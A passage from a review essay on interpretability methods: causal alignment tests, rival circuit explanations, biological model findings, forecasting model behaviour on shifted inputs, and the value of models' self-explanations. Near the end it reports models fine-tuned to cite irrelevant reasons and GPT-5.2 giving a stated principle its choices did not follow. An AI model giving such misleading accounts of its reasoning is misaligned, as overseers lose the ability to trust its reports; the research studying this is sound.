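where I is the identity matrix and the rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. The second term takes the source's values along those directions, and the first keeps everything else from the base. For example, if Q contains only the direction (1, 0), b is (3, 8) and s is (5, 2), the new activation is (5, 8). Training adjusts Q until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Wu and colleagues extended the method so that training also determines how many directions to swap.

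They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the price task perfectly. Two achieved an IIA of about 0.85, which was also Alpaca's accuracy on the task. One of these has an intermediate variable for each limit, and the other has one only for the lower limit. The remaining two peaked at about 0.72. One finds the midpoint between the limits and measures the amount's distance from it, and the other treats the pair of limits as a single variable. Random directions gave about 0.50 for the successful algorithms and 0.60 for the unsuccessful ones, so the two groups differ more in their improvement over this baseline than in their IIA.

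The two successful algorithms are compatible, since the first is a more detailed version of the second. But a high score can also hide detail that changes the interpretation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced distributed alignment search, reports a perfect match between a network and an algorithm with a variable for whether one word's meaning entails another's. On closer inspection, the researchers could split the network's version of this variable into parts that represented the identities of the words, so the perfect match did not show that the network stored entailment as a single fact.

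### Incompatible accounts that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained very small networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this in different ways, such as "A or B, and not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Because the networks were so small, the researchers could search exhaustively for explanations.

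In one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 possible assignments of logic gates to neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations. The researchers also used interchange interventions to test two complete algorithms. Both reached an IIA of 1, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

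When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but the researchers did not test language models.

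The choice of which part of an activation to swap creates more ambiguity. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, Q, but the theory behind it doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers may use any invertible map, they can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main one is that the network's activations retain all the information in the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and produce whatever activation leads to the required output, in which case the match reveals nothing about the network.

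Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They matched an algorithm for the indirect object task to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and reached an IIA of 100 per cent on examples held back from training. With linear maps, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test informative, but just for variables that the model stores as directions in its activations.

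Yavuz found a milder form of non-uniqueness in three ordinary language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that needed two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital. While a model answered the full question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with activations from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as France, to the correct one. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found that, in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was simple disruption.

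A model may be using a single method even when two different sets of neurons can each change its answer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five language models, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same procedure detected a difference in small transformers trained to follow two distinct rules, so it could have found separate mechanisms in the language models if they were large enough. The researchers conclude that the search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections.

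This makes Yavuz's result less worrying, since the separate subsets may carry the same information. The XOR networks remain a problem because rival accounts attribute different steps to the same network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that even such conflicting accounts may be acceptable if people want explanations only for prediction and control. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results.

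That defence works for claims about what a model will do, as long as the rival accounts agree on the cases that matter. If they disagree about a new input or intervention, researchers can test it and reject one of them. The defence is weaker for claims that a model lacks some mechanism. Suppose an auditor's account of a lending model passes every test and leaves out race. If another account that includes race passes the same tests, the auditor has not shown that the model doesn't use race.

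### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

When several circuits could explain a model's behaviour, researchers usually keep the one with the best faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this can lead them to choose the wrong one. To score a circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the model, often with activations from another prompt, and measure how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. The circuit's components may then receive inputs that never occur in normal operation. A circuit can score well because it performs well on these inputs, even if another circuit reproduces the model's behaviour more accurately.

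Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automated search methods had produced on four language tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the higher-scoring circuit matched fewer of the full model's answers on new prompts. In a separate test on altered versions of a published circuit for comparing years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the researchers replaced activations with those from other prompts, and in 53.4 per cent when they replaced them with zeros.

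To test their explanation, they chose 100 persistent errors and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the signals from the intact model. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the problem. Some of the disagreement may have a simpler cause, because the score compares probabilities while the check on new prompts compares final answers, and the two can rank circuits differently even without any distortion. The check also replaces signals from outside the circuit, so it does not measure how the circuit's components behave in the intact model.

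Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that no such score can establish a causal claim by itself. They want researchers to follow economists, who are expected to state the assumptions under which their data would reveal a cause. For example, researchers who patch activations assume that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu examined the text of ten papers on mechanistic interpretability and found that six discussed some of their assumptions but none had a section on them. They report that no paper in a sample of 30 had such a section either, but this is weak evidence because the people who classified those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

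Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that passing an alignment test is necessary but not sufficient for a correct account. They address the easier question of whether two models use the same mechanism, without identifying it. Their method changes components that do not affect the task and compares the models' internal representations. On the indirect object task, the average score was 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within another, but only 0.13 between the families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. If a small model shares its mechanism with a large one, researchers could study the small one instead, though they would still have to work out what the mechanism is.

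### Hypotheses from scientific models

To learn about causes in the world, researchers have to test what they find in a model on something other than the model. Models trained on biological data are a natural choice for trying this.

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a study of Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter DNA model built by Prima Mente. A classifier that uses Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Earlier work on such tests had looked mainly at methylation, a chemical mark on DNA. The study reports that nine sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

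The researchers then trained a simple logistic regression on fragment lengths, using data from 81 people. On a separate group of 25 people, it had an AUC-ROC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a model that used methylation. Combining length with methylation and estimates of which cells the fragments came from gave 0.84. But with so few people, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide, from 0.56 to 0.95 for length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the true difference could be small.

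The study tested the hypothesis on new patients, but not in a laboratory. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability reveals what drives the model's predictions, and that fragment length might reflect either the disease or how the data were collected. Length could also be a by-product of the disease, since it partly depends on how cells die. A by-product could still be used in a blood test, which needs only a reliable association, but a treatment that changed it would not help the patient. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That description is generous, because the study was a pilot with 25 test patients.

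Simpler methods could probably have produced the same hypothesis. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect tumours, and Goodfire's team had included length among the properties it probed for. The team could have changed the length of fragments in the input and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. It could also have trained the logistic regression on patients' data without using Pleiades. The features gave the researchers a reason to try length first, and Goodfire presents this kind of prioritisation as the main contribution. Nobody has measured how much time it saved compared with testing plausible properties in turn.

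A sparse autoencoder also did worse on a known biological target in Evo 2, another DNA model. One of the autoencoder's features responds to prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, reports that the feature identified them cleanly in some genomes but gave noisy results in others. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680.

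Gene regulation allows a more direct test of causal knowledge, because biologists can suppress one gene and measure how others respond. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used such experiments to check the features of Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on about 30 million cells or more. About half of Geneformer's features and a third of scGPT's matched known biology, such as the genes involved in cell division. Kendiukhov also tested causality inside the model by removing features from Geneformer. The typical effect on the model's predictions was more than twice as large for genes linked to the removed feature as for other genes.

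The experiments on real cells gave a different result. Kendiukhov examined 48 transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. If the models had learned which genes each one controls, suppressing it should have produced a response specifically in features linked to those genes. This happened for only three of the 48. Training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised the number to five, which suggests that the main limitation was the models, not the cells used to interpret them.

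In a second paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov traced how features influence one another from layer to layer. The direction of these effects agreed with the gene-suppression experiments 56.4 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Kendiukhov concludes from both papers that the models had mostly learned which genes are active together, and little about which genes control which. As in the asthma problem, two genes can be active together because a third controls them both.

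Kendiukhov also cites a companion study in which very simple statistics about individual genes predicted the results of gene-suppression experiments better than connections read from the models' attention weights. Biologists can test what a gene affects directly, without a model, by suppressing it and seeing which others respond. A model could still save them work by suggesting which of thousands of possible experiments to run first, but the features of Geneformer and scGPT would be poor guides. Models trained on the results of interventions might do better, because their data would at least reflect the difference between genes that are active together and genes that control each other.

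## Transferability: predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Lipton's goal of transferability is that a model should keep working when its inputs differ from its training data. Interpreting a model could help people predict where it will fail, though it does not make the model transfer better. An internal method serves this goal if researchers can use it to study a model only on familiar inputs and then predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones better than they could from its outputs.

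Researchers can forecast how a model will treat a whole class of unfamiliar inputs before running it on any of them, or they can wait until it has answered an unfamiliar question and check the answer by estimating whether it is right. For the check, they can use the model's activations on the new question, as long as they learned how to read them on familiar ones. Neither method is much use to testers who already have the unfamiliar inputs and the right answers, because they can run the model and count its mistakes.

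### Checking answers against a known mechanism

Huang and colleagues tested checks on Meta's eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly identified, and changed each task in two ways that should not affect how to solve it.

| Task | Variable in the known mechanism | Changes to the familiar version |
|---|---|---|
| Give the name that a sentence does not repeat | Whether that name came first or second | Chinese names; a reworded prompt |
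| Say whether a price lies between two limits | The result of the check on each limit | Another currency sign; typing errors |
| Name a city's country | The country | A prompt in Japanese; example cities all in one country |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | The position of the chosen option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra option that says "The correct answer is A" |
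| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages to identify; a reworded prompt |

The changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Huang and colleagues call the changed prompts out-of-distribution relative to the mechanism rather than the training data, because researchers often cannot inspect a model's training data. Some of the changed prompts may therefore resemble text that Llama saw in training.

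They compared several ways to predict whether an answer was right. A confidence score uses the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. An ordinary probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, and is trained on familiar questions to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They also trained probes at the *causal location*, the place where the known mechanism stores its variable.

 

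The most successful check, *counterfactual simulation*, reuses the interchange interventions with which researchers test causal claims about a model. For the name task, it works like this:

1. On familiar questions that the model answers correctly, find the part of its activations that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues did this with distributed alignment search, using 10,000 pairs of questions.
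2. Run the model on an unfamiliar question, such as one about Li Bai and Du Fu, and save that part of its activations. Suppose the model answers "Li Bai", the first name.
3. Run the model on a familiar question about Alice and Bob, but insert the saved values. If they record "first", the model should now answer "Alice", whatever the right answer was before the swap.
4. Repeat this with other familiar questions. The more often the swap has the expected effect, the more likely the answer "Li Bai" is to be right.

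The check relies on a model usually being right when it reaches an answer by its usual mechanism. But the mechanism can run normally and still record the wrong value. If researchers infer the expected value from the model's own answer, this mistake will pass the check. Huang and colleagues also let researchers infer the expected value from the question, but for the name task that means working out the right answer, which a confidence score does not require.

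Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These are the AUC-ROC scores for seven of the ten changed versions:

| Changed version | Best confidence score | Ordinary probe | Probe at the causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, another currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Cities, prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
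| Cities, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten versions, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement in AUC-ROC of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The table favours confidence scores because it gives the best of four variants in each row, and nobody could have known beforehand which one that would be.

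On familiar questions, the simpler methods were often as good. The ordinary probe scored 0.955 on prices, ahead of counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but its score fell to 0.627 when the prices used a new currency sign. On Chinese names, both the location and the method made a difference. Moving the probe to the causal location raised the score from 0.607 to 0.806, and replacing the probe with swaps raised the score to 0.997.

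Confidence scores also did well when the change was mild. With example cities from Vietnam, Llama's accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 per cent, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent. The best confidence score dropped to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

On MMLU, the advantage was small with the extra option (0.810 against 0.770), and confidence did slightly better on the familiar version. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little anyone knows about the mechanism. The questions range from abstract algebra to international law, but the variable they used captures only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, and a model can select its chosen option normally even after getting the algebra wrong.

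A feature can have a causal role without predicting the model's mistakes. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when its final answer is wrong.

The gains over confidence scores were largest for names and prices, where a few lines of code could supply the right answer. Counterfactual simulation also reruns the model for every swap, and Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required. They did not compare it with a black-box method that uses similar compute, such as asking the same question in several wordings and checking whether the answers agree.

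### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested forecasts of how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training data. One requires a string to have as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly.

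| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Familiar |
|) | False | False | Familiar |
| )( | True | False | Unfamiliar |

Every model labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly, but they gave different answers on unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six followed the counting rule on every unfamiliar string, and others came close to the nesting rule. Eighteen of the one-layer models did neither, and answered "true" whenever the first bracket was an opening one. This shortcut mislabels half of the familiar strings whose correct answer is "false", so the models cannot have relied on it there, and tests on familiar strings would not have revealed it. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut survives from early in training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

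To forecast a model's rule, Li and colleagues looked at which positions its attention heads attended to from the end of a familiar string. Nesting fails wherever more brackets have closed than opened so far. In some models, a head consistently gave these positions more attention than the rest, or consistently less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

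Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head leaned towards the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. However, 32 per cent of the models that leaned that way had no such head, so the method missed them. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on models they had not used to fit the predictors. They compared the heads with five general statistics about attention, and with a predictor that used only each model's depth, width and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training).

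| Predictor | AUC-ROC, random unseen models | AUC-ROC, models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knew a model's training settings could therefore forecast its rule better from other models trained with the same settings, if any were available, than by looking inside it. Looking inside helped when the settings were new. In this toy task, a tester could do even better by trying a few strings like ")(" on the model, so the forecast would be valuable only if nobody had thought of such a string.

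### Removing the patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict. They made every head spread its attention evenly, which erases the hierarchical patterns, and measured how the models then labelled unfamiliar strings.

The effect depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to the positions where nesting fails. In models with these heads, erasing the patterns weakened the nesting rule, as expected if the heads help to carry it out. *Sign-matching* heads attend to the failures only if the string also ends at one, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Their presence also predicted the nesting rule, but erasing the patterns made models with these heads follow the rule more closely. Altering one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

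This reversal appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all that a forecast can use, erasing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The two classifications group some heads differently, since a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to the failures on unfamiliar ones.

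Erasing the patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). Researchers who ran this ablation only on familiar strings could have concluded that the heads hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere.

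They repeated the forecast with 79 language models of about 19 million parameters, trained to turn statements into questions. A model that uses the structure of the sentence should turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules gave the same question for every training sentence.

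Here the predictive pattern was a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences, which predicted the structural rule in held-out models with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 per cent favoured the structural rule. The reported figures imply that about 40 per cent of the 20 models without one did so. Removing the heads changed behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

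### Whether a predictor has to be a cause

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The question-forming models seem to contradict this, since their heads predicted a rule that survived the heads' removal. But the heads could still contribute to the rule in the intact model, because other parts may compensate when they are removed. Li and colleagues call a negative ablation result weak evidence against a mechanism for this reason.

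Another difference between the two experiments is that Huang and colleagues predicted which of one model's answers were right, while Li and colleagues predicted which models in a large group had learned a rule. Across a group, the same training conditions may produce both a pattern and a rule, so the pattern can predict the rule without causing it. Such a correlation may fail when those conditions change. The hierarchical heads' AUC-ROC did fall from 0.85 to 0.73 on unseen training settings, though it remained well above chance.

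Researchers have better reason to expect a feature to remain informative if it has a causal role, but a mechanism can also change with the input. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of task variants to see whether circuits found on one variant would explain a model's behaviour on the other. They often did not. On the indirect object task, all three models tested had pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant.

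Such a change can itself be a warning. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same sums in digits and in words. For each format, they estimated how much every MLP unit contributed to the model's answers, and called the top 1 per cent of units the circuit. They measured the two circuits' overlap as the number of units in both divided by the number in either.

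| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | | |
| English | 36.4 | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9 | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The measure also worked for individual sums. When a model barely used its circuit for digits, its answer in words was almost always wrong. When it did use the circuit, the answer was more likely to be right but still uncertain, so the method predicts failure more reliably than success. Using it requires knowing that the model is good at one format, but not knowing the right answers. It works without a complete reverse-engineering of arithmetic, and it doesn't explain what the units compute.

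However, an output-based measure did as well or better. On Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared the circuit measure with probes and with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. In English, the circuit measure accounted for 11.0 per cent of the variation in correctness and entropy for 11.9 per cent. Entropy accounted for much more than the circuit measure in Spanish (20.4 against 5.3 per cent) and Italian (11.1 against 6.0 per cent). The circuit measure matched or beat the probes in every language. It also added some information that entropy lacked, so it could improve a check that already used entropy, but it would be a poor replacement for entropy.

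### Probes and sparse autoencoders on shifted data

A probe that uses only a few autoencoder features should have fewer accidental patterns to fit than one that uses raw activations. Google DeepMind predicted that such probes would generalise better, but judged this largely false after tests like the one on harmful requests.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the same prediction on eight of their data sets. They trained each probe on ordinary examples and tested it on 300 altered ones. They changed the language in three data sets, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three, and used harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests in the other two. Logistic regression on the model's own activations generally did better than a probe on autoencoder features.

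One possible reason was that the autoencoder probes had picked up irrelevant features. One probe was supposed to detect the phrase "living room", but its eight features included one for materials used in scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the most relevant. This raised the AUC-ROC on altered examples by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. These modest gains show that irrelevant features explain part of the problem in these cases.

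*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested how well sparse autoencoder features and linear probes can detect, from a model's activations, whether a question can be answered from the supplied text. On familiar data, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for the probes. On other data sets, the accuracy of both methods varied widely. A few features matched the probe on one of these sets, and both methods did much worse on a set about celebrities. Some features do transfer, which is mildly encouraging, but a user would have to identify them without labelled examples from the new data.

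Both methods may struggle with new combinations of familiar concepts. In an invented example, a model stores three concepts in two activation values. Concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (0.7, 0.7). Familiar texts contain either A and B, which gives (1, 1), or B and C, which gives (0.7, 1.7). A probe can detect C in these texts without error by checking whether the second value is high. But a text with A and C gives (1.7, 0.7), so the probe will miss C.

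*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies this problem, which arises when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. In a toy example, even autoencoders trained with the correct concept strengths failed on a combination of concepts missing from the training data. *Sparse coding* succeeded. It runs a new search for the few concepts that best account for each activation, instead of using a fixed encoder. If the same holds in language models, the failure comes partly from how autoencoders calculate features, not from the idea of describing activations with a few concepts.

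Results from image models are more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did better on unfamiliar images than those built on the original representations, for every model except a ResNet. Autoencoders trained without the sparsity penalty did about as well as the original representations, which suggests that sparsity produced the gain. The autoencoders had also trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which may have made its classes easier to predict. The failure of autoencoder probes on shifted text therefore does not hold for sparse features in general.

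### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that applies this kind of prediction to much stronger models. It is based on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which AI systems solve olympiad-level problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change or will fail on most of the altered versions.

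To generate the altered versions, mathematicians write each solution as a short program whose inputs can vary. The organisers can then change the numbers, reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant information or introduce typing errors, and still know the right answer. In other versions, they remove a premise to test whether a model identifies the problem as unsolvable.

Such changes can make strong models much less accurate. In examples the organisers selected, rephrasing one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100 to 60 per cent, and typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another from 60 to 30 per cent. Moving a problem's mathematics to a different subject reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy from 60 to 10 per cent.

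No results from the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* appear to be public as of early December 2026, and its website lists the workshop for 11 December. The available scores come from two baselines that the organisers tried on an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A probe predicted robustness with up to 58.4 per cent accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its reasoning reached 69.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe did only slightly better than guessing, and with reported spreads of 7.5 and 10.1 points, it is unclear which baseline is better.

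The rules let entrants use weights, activations, token probabilities and other black-box statistics, so internal and output-based methods can compete on the same cases. The organisers' planned baselines do not include the most obvious alternative, rewording the problem and running the model again to see whether its answer changes. An internal method that cannot beat this would have little practical value for changes to the problem that people know how to generate.

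### What a test on a frontier model would need

A test on one of the most capable models would need inputs that are unfamiliar in a relevant way. Such a model has seen so much text that a new currency sign or a translated prompt may be routine. The testers could use newly written problems, as the challenge does, or a real deployment in which conditions later changed. They should keep the type of change secret from the people who build the predictors, so that they can't train a probe on examples of it.

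Anyone building these predictors would also need access to activations, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders, and a mechanism to look for. Huang and colleagues relied on published accounts of how models do simple tasks, and swapped activations at a few known positions. A frontier model may write thousands of words of reasoning and use other software before it answers. Nobody has a comparable account of how it does this, and the weak result on MMLU suggests that a partial account may give only a small advantage.

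Researchers who forecast a model's behaviour should state, before anyone runs it on the unfamiliar inputs, which kinds of input it will fail on and how often. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to learn which internal patterns go with which behaviour, but researchers cannot do this with frontier models. They might instead use successive versions of one model, or smaller models from the same family, but they would then have to show that the patterns go with the same behaviour in the large model.

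The comparison should give every method the same budget. Output-based baselines should include confidence scores, agreement between answers to reworded questions, and additional behavioural tests. Another useful baseline is a forecast by people or a language model given the studied model's answers to familiar questions but not its activations.

The test must also be large enough to show which methods are more accurate. The plan for the AIMO challenge includes about 240 test cases, from 30 problems and at least eight models. If a method is right 70 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent margin of error on 240 independent cases is about 6 percentage points either way. The true margin would be wider, because several cases share each problem.

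Finally, the testers should report results at a realistic failure rate. Huang and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but a deployed model may be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. Suppose a check flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. In a balanced test, 89 per cent of the flagged answers would be wrong. Among 10,000 answers from the deployed model, the check would flag 80 of the 100 wrong answers but also 990 right ones, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged answers would be wrong.

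## Informativeness: what internal readouts add to a model's answers

A model can give people useful information without revealing how it works. Lipton compares this to a PhD student asking an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student cannot combine the advice with what they already know. The adviser's reasons would help, even if they didn't describe what happened in the adviser's brain.

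Informativeness does not require a mechanism, so a readout of a model's internals has to be judged against everything else that could accompany an answer, including similar cases, sources and the model's own explanation. This black-box baseline is much stronger now than when Lipton listed the goals of interpretability in 2016, because language models can explain their answers in words, which the image classifiers and risk scores of that time could not do.

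### What a model's own explanation is worth

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well language models' explanations help an observer predict what the models will do. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, who differs in at most two recorded features. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

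gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the observer's mistakes that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, for example, the gain is 20 per cent.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack.

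But for each model, between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

### The elicitation confounder

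An investigator who uses a sparse autoencoder to find out why a model rejects certain loans may credit the autoencoder with finding a reason the model would have given if asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the *elicitation confounder*. To avoid it, researchers have to compare the tool's results with those of an investigator who has the same record of the model's answers and can also ask the model for its explanation.

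They prove a limit on how much a readout can add. Let X be a new input and Y the model's yes-or-no answer to it. Let D be the answers the investigator has already seen, V the model's own explanation and W the internal readout. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible prediction of Y, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the extra information that the readout gives about the answer to someone who already has everything else. It is measured in nats, and learning the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides about 0.69 nats. A readout that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, and one that adds no information cannot raise it.

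The proof relies on the best predictor always choosing the likelier answer, so a readout can raise its accuracy by at most the average amount the readout shifts the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality limits this average shift in terms of how much information the readout adds.

The actual gain in accuracy can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 70 per cent without the readout, and the readout moves this to 90 per cent in half the cases and to 50 per cent in the rest. The readout then carries about 0.10 nats, so the limit is 23 percentage points. But "yes" is still at least as likely as "no" in every case, so the readout can't improve on always guessing "yes", and accuracy stays at 70 per cent.

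The limit applies to an ideal predictor, who overlooks nothing in the record. Real investigators can gain from a readout that contains nothing new, because it may draw their attention to something they missed. So if investigators do better with a tool, that does not prove the tool supplied information missing from the outputs.

### 720 models with planted rules

To control what a model reveals about itself, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or flagging policy violations. Every input had ten named fields, such as a car's brand and price. Each model followed its own randomly generated decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully and a third to cite fields that had no effect on the decision. They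 did not train the rest to explain their decisions.

GPT-5.1 acted as the investigator. It saw a model's decisions on ten random inputs, sometimes with one further kind of information, and wrote down the rule that it thought the model followed. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 other inputs. To obtain a model's explanation, the researchers started its reply with its decision and the word "because", and let it continue. The percentages of correct predictions were as follows:

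| Information added to the ten answers | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
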